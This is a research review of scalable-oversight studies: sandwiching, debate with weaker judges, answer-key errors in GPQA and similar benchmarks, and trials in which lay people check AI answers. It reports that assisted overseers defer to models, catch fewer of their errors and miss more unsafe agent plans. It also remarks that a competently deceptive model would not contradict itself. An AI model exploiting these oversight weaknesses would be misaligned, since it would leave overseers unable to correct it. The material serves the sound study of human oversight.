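
In other sets, "non-expert" refers to very different people. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of questions with several right options each, has a baseline from Mechanical Turk workers who earned 84 cents per question. The researchers threw out answers given in under a minute. The workers picked exactly the right options 17.9% of the time. This figure is not comparable with GPQA's 34%, because the scoring is stricter and the pay and effort differ at least as much.

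### Scores that come from the selection

Most people now use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Rein's team kept a question for it if both experts answered correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong, so the low non-expert score on Diamond is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

This effect can be large. If three non-experts each had an independent 34% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, all three would fail on about 287 questions and exactly one would succeed on about 444. Keeping only those 731 questions leaves 444 right answers out of 2,193, or 20%. The non-experts appear to do worse than chance on these questions, but three new non-experts would again score 34% on them.

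The same thing happens to expert scores. If two experts each have a 65% chance of answering any question correctly and the researchers keep only the questions both got right, those two experts score 100% on that set by construction, but new experts would still score 65%.

Questions do differ in difficulty, so Diamond is probably harder for outsiders and clearer to specialists than the rest of GPQA. Measuring by how much would require testing new people on the Diamond questions, and without that test no human baseline for Diamond is quite right. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of model scores, gives human results of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders on the 198 questions, but those figures come from the full pool before any filtering.

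### Finding the mistake in a solution

A person who picks an option can succeed without following any reasoning. One GPQA question on quantum computing misuses a technical term and has a wrong coefficient in its answer, yet a physicist could still tell which option the writer meant. The options also help a great deal, at least for language models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models medical exam questions with and without the options, and their mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. (Some exam questions make little sense without their options, which may account for part of the drop.)

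An overseer usually gets a single answer and an argument for it, and has to notice any wrong step without an alternative answer for comparison. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for studying this, with long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts' notes on what is wrong. Four cover medical exam questions, GPQA Diamond, university-level mathematics and science, and programming. The fifth has arguments about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, which experts marked sentence by sentence.

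Each question asks which of two sentences is grammatical in Lojban, a constructed language. One program generated the grammatical sentence, another confirmed it, and the wrong option is a scrambled copy. The main reviewer had worked with Lojban since 2009, chaired the committee that defines it and produced its longest translation. The questions are close to ideal for a study of lay overseers because very few people know Lojban and the answers do not rest on expert opinion alone. However, a second experienced speaker disputed 18 of the 48 questions, since Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking certain rules makes a sentence ungrammatical.

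For the GPQA questions, Recchia and colleagues asked experts, most with PhDs, to improve flawed solutions drafted by a model so that they would fool a non-expert who had time, a search engine and a calculator. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts. Irving and Askell worried that people who know a field have seldom practised lying about it. This method is one answer, because the experts could take their time and start from a draft. But there is no human baseline for this dataset, so we don't know how many non-experts the solutions would fool.

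Asking judges to identify the error in a solution helps show whether they rejected it for the right reason or by luck. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, which tested models from 2024 and 2025, several models were about equally good at saying whether a GPQA solution was flawed, but GPT-4o was worse than the others at identifying the flaw. The table shows how often the best model and the human experts identified the error given in the reference notes.

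| Flawed material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Contract and evidence law | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| The same, but with the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the hardest case for both people and models. A reader who already knows the program has a bug has little reason to look further when the argument concludes that it has one.

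Clinicians may miss fewer than the two-thirds of medical errors that the low human scores suggest, because a solution can have several faults and an expert who names a real one that is not in the notes gets no credit. A language model also decided whether two descriptions matched, and it may have favoured descriptions written the way models write. The medical baseline comes from a single clinician, while the surgery baseline is a majority vote of three.

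The medical dataset also has a selection effect. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 questions so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong, then had two clinicians answer each one. Neither clinician reached the official answer on 97 questions, so the researchers excluded these as unreliable. This was sensible, but the exclusion alone raised one clinician's agreement with the official answers from 52% to about 75%.

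Clinicians' answers may also depend on what they know about the model. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model got only 20% of such questions right. The clinician who had answered every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians' rates hardly changed. If a study of lay overseers uses mostly questions that the AI gets wrong, telling the overseers so might make a large difference.

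### When the model passes the experts

By late 2026 the best models far exceeded the human scores on GPQA. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond in October. Vals AI, another testing company, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September in *GPQA Diamond* (2026) and no longer runs the test on new models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models score 94.7%, above the expert baseline. The models had probably seen some of the questions before, since they could reconstruct about one in four from the answer options alone, but their accuracy held up on the rest.

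Individual specialists then no longer form the upper layer of the sandwich, because they are more likely to be wrong than the model. Researchers therefore cannot settle a dispute between a lay overseer and the model by asking one specialist. They still have the answer key, which several experts made with more time and a chance to correct one another. But the key also needs checking, and it matters more as the model improves.

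In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong official answer and, for simplicity, the model never gives any of those wrong answers.

| Model's accuracy on the 950 sound questions | Real errors | Apparent errors caused by the key | Key's share of all apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

The catch rate suffers most, because researchers calculate it on these apparent errors. An overseer who rightly accepts the model's answer to a question with a bad key counts as having missed a mistake, and one who wrongly rejects it counts as having caught one. On Diamond, a model that scores 96.3% misses about seven questions. Recchia and colleagues had removed seven Diamond questions because their experts disagreed with the original writers. The two sets of seven may not be the same questions, but clearly few errors are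 left for measuring a catch rate.

Physicists have since checked their own field's answer keys for errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched questions from six benchmarks to people who work in the relevant subfield. For three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the auditors reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol. Only four were real model errors. In one of the other cases, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key gave $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same value.

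An audit of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-written test, raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7% by cutting the set from 202 questions to 116. The model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the audit and about 91 after. The auditors looked only at questions that the model had failed every time in an earlier run, so they would have missed any question where the model and the answer key were wrong in the same way. The true score on sound questions could therefore be somewhat lower than 78.7%, though the experts had reasons for each question they removed.

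The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller vetted set. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

### Mending the sandwich

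Expert audits are slow, so researchers have looked for statistical signs of a bad question. One sign is that many good models agree on the same "wrong" answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal flagged medical questions on which at least eight of 12 models agreed in this way. Such flags can save experts a lot of time. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that up to 84% of the questions its method picked out were problematic. But flags also miss many flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tried several automatic signals on 373 questions from MMLU, a broad exam set that Bowman and colleagues also gave to lay participants. The signals found between two and four of the nine questions that experts had judged flawed.

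Another remedy is to write harder questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests, among other things, problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check, such as certain open problems in mathematics. These would suit oversight research well because a layperson could judge a proposed solution and a program could then check the verdict without an expert. But the programs need auditing too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, are broken. Questions that a program can check may also be unlike the medical and legal questions that make oversight hard.

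The easiest way to restore the sandwich is to oversee a weaker model. Recchia and colleagues point out that on several of their tasks, one can find a poor model to judge a better one, with experts or a still better model providing the reference. In that setup, a model also replaces the layperson.

### A weak model in place of the layperson

A weak model can judge thousands of answers in a few hours, whereas hiring people takes weeks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used this speed to compare debate with other methods on nine tasks, including GPQA, making about five million calls to language models. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments, and the judges included weaker models. Every question had two answer options.

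Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign to it. The comparison with judges who answered alone is more informative. Most judges did clearly better with debate than answering alone when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, as in GPQA, debate helped a little or not at all, and these cases are closer to a real expertise gap.

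Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the AI picks the answer it prefers and argues for it to the judge. Judges tended to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right on 84% of the questions without hidden information, so such a judge can have high overall accuracy but catch very few of the AI's wrong answers. In debates where one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

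Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They compared this with open consultancy for five pairs of models. In three pairs, debate added 7 to 16 points to a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally, and judges' catch rate for wrong solutions rose by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

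In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often only summarised the critic's opinion. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under debate, seemingly because a critic was present. Later rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so one independent criticism was as good as a full debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable, which alone could explain the result.

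There are several reasons to doubt that a layperson would behave like these judges. Weak models have broad but shallow knowledge. Even the worst of Nananukul and Kejriwal's 14 models scored 67.5% on the medical licensing questions, above the 60% that human candidates need to pass. Such a model can handle the term "early diastolic murmur", which a layperson would get stuck on. But a layperson can notice that an answer sounds evasive, look something up or spend half an hour on one step. Weak and strong models are also trained on much of the same text, often by the same company, so they may share mistakes that a person would not make. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges favoured debaters from the same model family as the judges, and found that judges often preferred an answer because of its position.

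There is also slight evidence that weak models make different mistakes from stronger ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 Diamond questions as suspicious. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible option, marked wrong in the answer key, of the kind GPQA's writers had devised to mislead non-experts. The key may be wrong on some of the six. If it is right, the weaker models knew too little to find that option plausible, and testing them would not show whether people are misled by it.

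## The first experiment with AI-assisted lay people, and its re-analysis

Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published their sandwiching experiment in November 2022. They let lay people question an unreliable chatbot however they liked and counted how many exam questions the people then got right. They mainly wanted to test whether existing models and question sets were suitable for such experiments, and they called the method itself a trivial baseline. But lay people using the chatbot did much better than either the chatbot or lay people alone, which seemed encouraging for human oversight. Other researchers later reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation.

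### Five people and a chatbot

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, whose 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Five people hired through a data-labelling company answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. (Another five did a timed reading task.) The chatbot was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. Participants had to ask it the questions themselves. They could also restart the conversation, which was useful because the model rarely contradicted its earlier statements.

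Participants gave an answer and a confidence level for each question, and the researchers then showed them the correct answer. Showing the answers broke the sandwiching rule against expert help. It probably taught the participants little about the subjects, since only two of the four people whose results counted did better in the second half of the assisted questions than in the first. But it may have taught them when to trust the model, which they reported was good at facts and bad at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Real overseers would have to learn this without seeing the correct answers.

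| Who answered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 6 |
| Participants alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 10 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 |
| Model, shown five solved questions first | 61.9% | 4 |
| Model, also reasoning step by step, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 16 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 12 |
| Participants with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 18 |
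| Experts (estimate) | 90% | – |

The model's help closed more than half of the gap between the participants and the experts:

$$\frac{75.4 - 57.2}{90 - 57.2} = 0.55$$

Copying the model's best answers every time would have closed 26% of it, so the participants did more than copy.

The 55% is approximate because no experts took the test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, estimates expert accuracy at 89.8% from the scores of people at the 95th percentile of the original exams, such as 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where such scores were unavailable, the researchers made an educated guess. The help would have closed 65% of the gap if true expert accuracy were 85%, and 48% if it were 95%.

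The assisted and unassisted questions were also different random samples of 100, so one sample may have been easier. With samples of this size, the standard error of the 18-point improvement could be as large as 7 points. The improvement is therefore very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The model was also barely better than the participants, so the experiment was a weak test of whether people can oversee a more capable model. When the researchers asked the model directly, it scored the same as the average participant. Its best score, 65.6%, was no better than that of a vote among four unaided people.

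### The participants who knew too much

All these figures exclude one of the five participants, who scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four. The researchers also excluded one person from the reading group, who scored 89%, compared with 49% for the rest. Both had outscored the model at its best, so its ability did not lie between theirs and the experts', as sandwiching requires. Based on other interactions with the two, the researchers thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

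A score of 84% is too far above the rest to be luck, but removing this person probably changed the main result only slightly. With all five participants, the unaided average would have been 62.6%. If the removed participant had also scored 84% with the model, the assisted average would have been 77.1%, and the help would have closed 53% of the gap instead of 55%. If the model had lowered their score to the others' average of 75.4%, the help would have closed 47% of the gap.

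However, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, removing the strongest people makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. The need to remove them also shows that we can't infer much about what people know from the label "lay". One in five of the people hired for the exam questions did better than the model, and the researchers found this out only by testing them.

### More confident than correct

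With the model's help, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. They were slightly underconfident without it, since they were right 57% of the time, and about five points overconfident with it.

Overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others in an average, so the researchers also computed a calibration error. They sorted answers by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with how often it was right, and averaged the differences. If people who say "80%" are right 70% of the time, that group's difference is 10 points. The error doubled from 6 to 12 points when people had the model's help.

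The pooled votes were worse. On 84 of the 100 questions, the participants' combined confidence was the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. So about 16 of the 22 wrong answers were given with near certainty. An expert who rechecked only the less certain answers would have found about six of the 22.

The pooling rule may have contributed to this, because it treats the participants' mistakes as independent even though all four had talked to the same model. Pooling raised accuracy by 8.8 points when people worked alone but by only 2.6 when they had the model, as we would expect if the model had led several of them to the same wrong answer.

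### What the transcripts show

Participants developed some sensible habits, such as asking the model for definitions before asking it the whole question. One question was what kind of legal provision restricts a buyer to building single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. A participant asked the model to define three of the four options, then asked which of the three would cover such a restriction. The model explained that a negative covenant is a promise not to do certain things, a definition that a lay person could match to the deed. The participant restarted the conversation, asked the model the whole question, got the same answer and was right. Another participant wrote that asking for facts and definitions first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

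Similar habits failed on a question about which leadership style made people work most in a 1939 experiment, because restarting does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time. A participant asked about the experiment in general, then asked in fresh conversations whether the answer was the laissez-faire style and whether it was the authoritarian one. The model said no both times and kept praising leaders who involve their followers. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

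In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues used the transcripts to show that longer questioning was associated with worse answers on the MMLU questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. The difference was larger in a second set of data from the same researchers, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

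This suggested to Recchia and colleagues that people simply answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People need little conversation to answer a question they already know, and they usually get it right. If this explanation is correct, the participants could have beaten the model without being any good at judging what it told them.

The transcripts do not prove this. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if people carefully weigh what they hear. And someone who had decided to copy the model would need only one message, not five. The participant with the property question was clearly doing more than copying.

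In the timed reading task, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. The model's help raised accuracy from 48.6% to 76.8%, and the length of the conversation made no difference. Participants could check the model by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the story, which they could not do with the exam questions.

### Know or defer: a calculation

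How well would people do if they really did just answer what they knew and copy the rest? Suppose a person knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and submits the model's answer to the others. If the model is right on a share $m$ of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, then

$$\text{assisted accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,m$$

A person's unaided score is higher than $k$ because it includes lucky guesses. Someone who guesses among four options whenever they don't know will score $k + (1-k)/4$. For the participants' 57.2%, this gives

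$$k = \frac{0.572 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.43$$

The model was also right 57.2% of the time, so the predicted accuracy is $0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572$, or 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%.

The hypothetical person behind this prediction never evaluates the model's answers. Out of 100 questions, they answer 43 from their own knowledge and copy the model on the other 57, of which it gets about 33 right. Their catch rate is 43%, because on questions the model gets wrong, they are right only if they already knew the answer. Working alone, they would have got 57% of those questions right, since some of their guesses would have been lucky. The model's help therefore raises their overall accuracy by 18 points but lowers their catch rate by 14 points.

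Subtracting $m$ from the assisted accuracy gives the person's advantage over the model, $k(1-m)$. This advantage shrinks as the model improves, even if the person's knowledge stays the same.

| Model's accuracy | Predicted assisted accuracy | Advantage over the model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% | 18.4 points | 56% |
| 80% | 88.6% | 8.6 points | 96% |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 points | 113% |
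| 95% | 97.1% | 2.1 points | 122% |

The last column keeps expert accuracy at 90%. Anyone who looked only at that column would conclude that oversight was improving, even though the overseer was contributing less and less.

The result also depends heavily on who judges. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5% on the test, which corresponds to a $k$ of only 0.13. With the same model, they should reach 63%. The participant whom the researchers removed has a $k$ of 0.79 and should reach 91%, slightly above the estimate for experts.

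### How far to trust the calculation

The match between 75.6% and 75.4% is partly luck. The model scored 57.2% when asked directly, but participants often asked it to reason in steps, which improved its accuracy when the researchers did it. If participants were in effect consulting a model that is right 65.6% of the time, the prediction rises to 80.4%, which is higher than they scored.

The formula also assumes that people can tell when they know an answer, which seems reasonable here because the participants were fairly well calibrated without the model. It further assumes that knowledge is all or nothing, which is doubtful because a person can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

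The most important assumption is that what the person knows is independent of what the model gets right. In practice, people and models tend to find the same questions hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses human and model answers to 3,957 questions on tasks relevant to AI safety. A vote of three people was right on 62.5% of them, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, compared with about 22% if their mistakes were independent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall with lay people and GPT-5-mini, where the figure was 8.9% and independence would imply about 15%.

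In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41. If what Bowman's participants knew had been equally correlated with what their model got right, they would have known the answers to only about 20% of the questions it got wrong, instead of 43%. By answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they didn't, they would then have scored about 65.5%. That is ten points less than they did score, and the difference would have to come from something else, such as useful questioning. The correlation may have been lower in 2022, since the model was much weaker and the questions were different, but nobody has published the figure. The calculation therefore shows only that the participants could have reached their score without judging the model's answers.

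The formula also assumes that a person who defers gets the answer the model would have given on its own. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested 650 people on MMLU questions from five subjects, with either GPT-4o or a weaker model. These are the results for people who could consult GPT-4o straight away, with predictions calculated as above.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | Know-or-defer prediction | People with GPT-4o |
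|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| High-school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 88% | 70% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 74% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 98% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 90% | 79% |

The prediction is too high in every subject, and in four of the five subjects, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. One reason is that people often failed to get the model's best answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so people put the questions in their own words and sometimes left out information needed to answer them. In the sample transcripts that Bowman and colleagues published, participants often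 gave the model the full wording of the question.

The prediction about catch rates has held up better. Shi and colleagues showed some of their raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Where Sonnet was wrong, a vote of three unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a vote of three assisted raters. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% unaided and 61.7% assisted, because assistance raised accuracy where Sonnet was right.

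## Trials since 2025 of lay people checking AI answers

Bowman and colleagues' participants already knew many of the answers, so they could beat the model without judging anything it told them. Later researchers tried to rule that out by choosing questions that lay people can't answer, or an AI that is often wrong. People in these trials are usually about as accurate as the AI that helps them. In two large trials, they also caught fewer of its mistakes than people who worked alone.

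### Questions that lay people can't answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues report two studies. For Study 1, they recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question.

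Recchia and colleagues gave each person four questions, exactly three of which the model answered correctly when asked directly. They told people that the model was usually right and taught them the habits that had seemed to help Bowman's participants, such as asking for facts first and testing each option in a fresh conversation. With the model's help, people were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

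Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation, as in a single-round debate. This made them more cautious. The odds they gave to the model's answer typically tripled, compared with a fivefold rise in the other group. They were also right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% in the other group, but they did not improve significantly more than that group. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the model's errors in advance, so that benefit needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

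Each of the 192 people had one question that the model got wrong. They answered 72 of these correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had given the right answer after all. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one had asked an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful. In the other 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Only those 40, or 21% of the model's mistakes, look like successful oversight.

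This kind of questioning also probably wouldn't work on a better model, since a model that is consistently wrong, or that deceives competently, would not contradict itself. To see whether any participant had found a strategy that others could use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 new questions. The best participant's conversations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but they were long and may simply have given the model more steps in which to correct itself.

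### Twenty minutes of research on each question

Participants in Study 1 had seven minutes with a chatbot, which may be too little, and could not look anything up. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 or more per question. Participants first said which answer they thought more likely. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, searched the web for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final verdict. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always; it was right on three-quarters of the questions.

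Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word. According to GPT-4, one word means to cry and the other to scream, and its list included looking up both.

The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people who did not were right 74% of the time. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a lay person's research in a useful direction, so better guidance might still work. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. The difference disappeared among the 39 who came later and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. (Experience in medicine or law made no significant difference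 either.)

The participants scored slightly below the AI whose answers they were checking, despite a combined 1,700 hours or so of research, assuming everyone used their full 20 minutes.

Their scores were also very similar. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each of 48 questions right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{48}} = 0.063$$

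or about 6 percentage points. In the group without guidance it was only 4. If everyone had copied GPT-4 every time, they would all have scored 75% and the standard deviation would have been zero. The participants must therefore have tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. Copying would explain that, though so would a mixture of questions that are easy for everybody and questions that are hard for everybody.

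### Confirmation bias

When GPT-4 was wrong, researching the question left people more confident in its answer than they had been just after reading it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes, which in this case came from the AI.

Suppose a wrong answer about surgery contains five claims, four of them true, and its conclusion depends on the false one. A person who looks up only the four true claims will confirm them all and become surer of the conclusion. The wrong solution to the rope-and-pulley problem is misleading in the same way, because its principle, formula and arithmetic all pass a check. Psychologists also describe automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Doing more research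 ought to help people who haven't looked for evidence, but it may make things worse for those who look only for support.

The result does not prove that the participants searched or read in a one-sided way. Good evidence, properly weighed, should on average lower people's confidence in a wrong answer, but the questions that misled GPT-4 may be the ones on which web pages mislead people too. An experiment could test this by showing half of the participants a wrong answer to a question and the other half the right one, then letting both groups research it. Study 2 instead showed everyone GPT-4's own answer.

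The research was not useless, either. People moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

### Ten people who never saw the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions with web searches alone. They averaged 73%, the same as the people who had both GPT-4's answers and its research guidance. Two of the ten scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main study (90% and 88%), and another two scored lower than 98% of them (58% and 50%).

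Ten people are far too few to show whether seeing the AI's answers held back the best researchers among the 106, and the ten were not assigned to this group at random. Their scores varied so much that the true average for such people could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Without the top two, the group's average falls to 69%. On average, the AI's answers may therefore have helped people, harmed them or made no difference.

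The spread of the scores is more informative than the average. The standard deviation was 12 points in the group that did not see the AI's answers, compared with 4 and 6 points in the two groups that did. That is a large difference even with only ten people, although it might reflect who joined the first group. If it is real, the AI's answers pulled both weak and strong researchers towards the AI's score. This would help the weak ones but waste the skill of those best able to catch a mistake.

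### Larger tests on oversight tasks

The trial by Shi and colleagues has far more data, with 35,613 judgements by 416 raters. Most of its tasks resemble monitoring an AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, as mentioned earlier, when raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet. For other raters, Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to them. Their catch rate was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help.

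| Help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Change in human accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 65.3% | +7.3 points | −16.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 63.4% | +11.5 points | −14.4 points | +2.0 points |

The gains and losses nearly cancelled out because the AI was right nearly twice as often as it was wrong.

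When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three answers was right, only 11% of the raters who picked one of the three chose the right one on a task about detecting lies, and 16% did on a task about values. Raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, and the order was random, so they must have found the wrong answer more convincing on its merits. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, which left raters little to work out for themselves.

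Raters also missed more unsafe plans when they had AI help, an error that matters a great deal for safety. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They did not randomise the kinds of help in a way that would show cause and effect, so differences between the raters may explain part of the result. They also defined the AI's errors by the answers each model gave alone, which may differ from the advice a rater saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. Many of the tasks need no special training, so the trial is better evidence about how help changes people's judgement than about the expertise gap.

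Xu and colleagues included harder expert questions. On 88 questions from GPQA Diamond, a majority vote of lay people was right 44% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam the figures were 12.5% and 19.3%. Across all their tasks, the researchers then picked out the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. This raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

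That amounts to about eight more correct answers on the 46 questions the model got right, and about four more on the 76 it got wrong. The gain of four could easily be due to chance, but the catch rate did not fall, whereas it did in the trial by Shi and colleagues. The rate may have had less room to fall here, because people were seldom right on such hard questions to begin with.

### Saying "I don't know"

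An overseer who can't judge an answer can still help by saying so, because someone else can then check it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI in the experiments nearly always got wrong.

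With no money at stake, people without the AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People who could consult it declined 1% to 6%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically. Because the AI was almost always wrong, accuracy in these experiments roughly measures how often people caught its errors, and it fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

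In one experiment, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Those without the AI were right on 33% of the questions and wrong on 46%, losing about 1.3 cents per question. Those with the AI were right on 17% and wrong on 81%, losing about 6.4 cents per question. Still, the payments made people with the AI consult it less often and raised their accuracy from 10% to 17%. In two later experiments, every question came with a reminder of the payments. People with the AI then declined 7 to 8% of the questions, still far below the roughly 40% among people without it.

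Film details are not expert knowledge, and people can reasonably expect an AI to know about films. It is also unusual for an AI to be wrong nearly every time. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is mostly right.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people become more careful after dealing with a bad AI for a while depends on whether they learn the right answers. The team wrote 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, on which students averaged 47%. Participants discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

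When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Without the correct answers, people did not learn from several conversations with an AI that was always wrong that it was unreliable.

This supports the suspicion that Bowman and colleagues' participants learned when to trust the model partly from seeing the correct answers.

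### Novices who outscore experts

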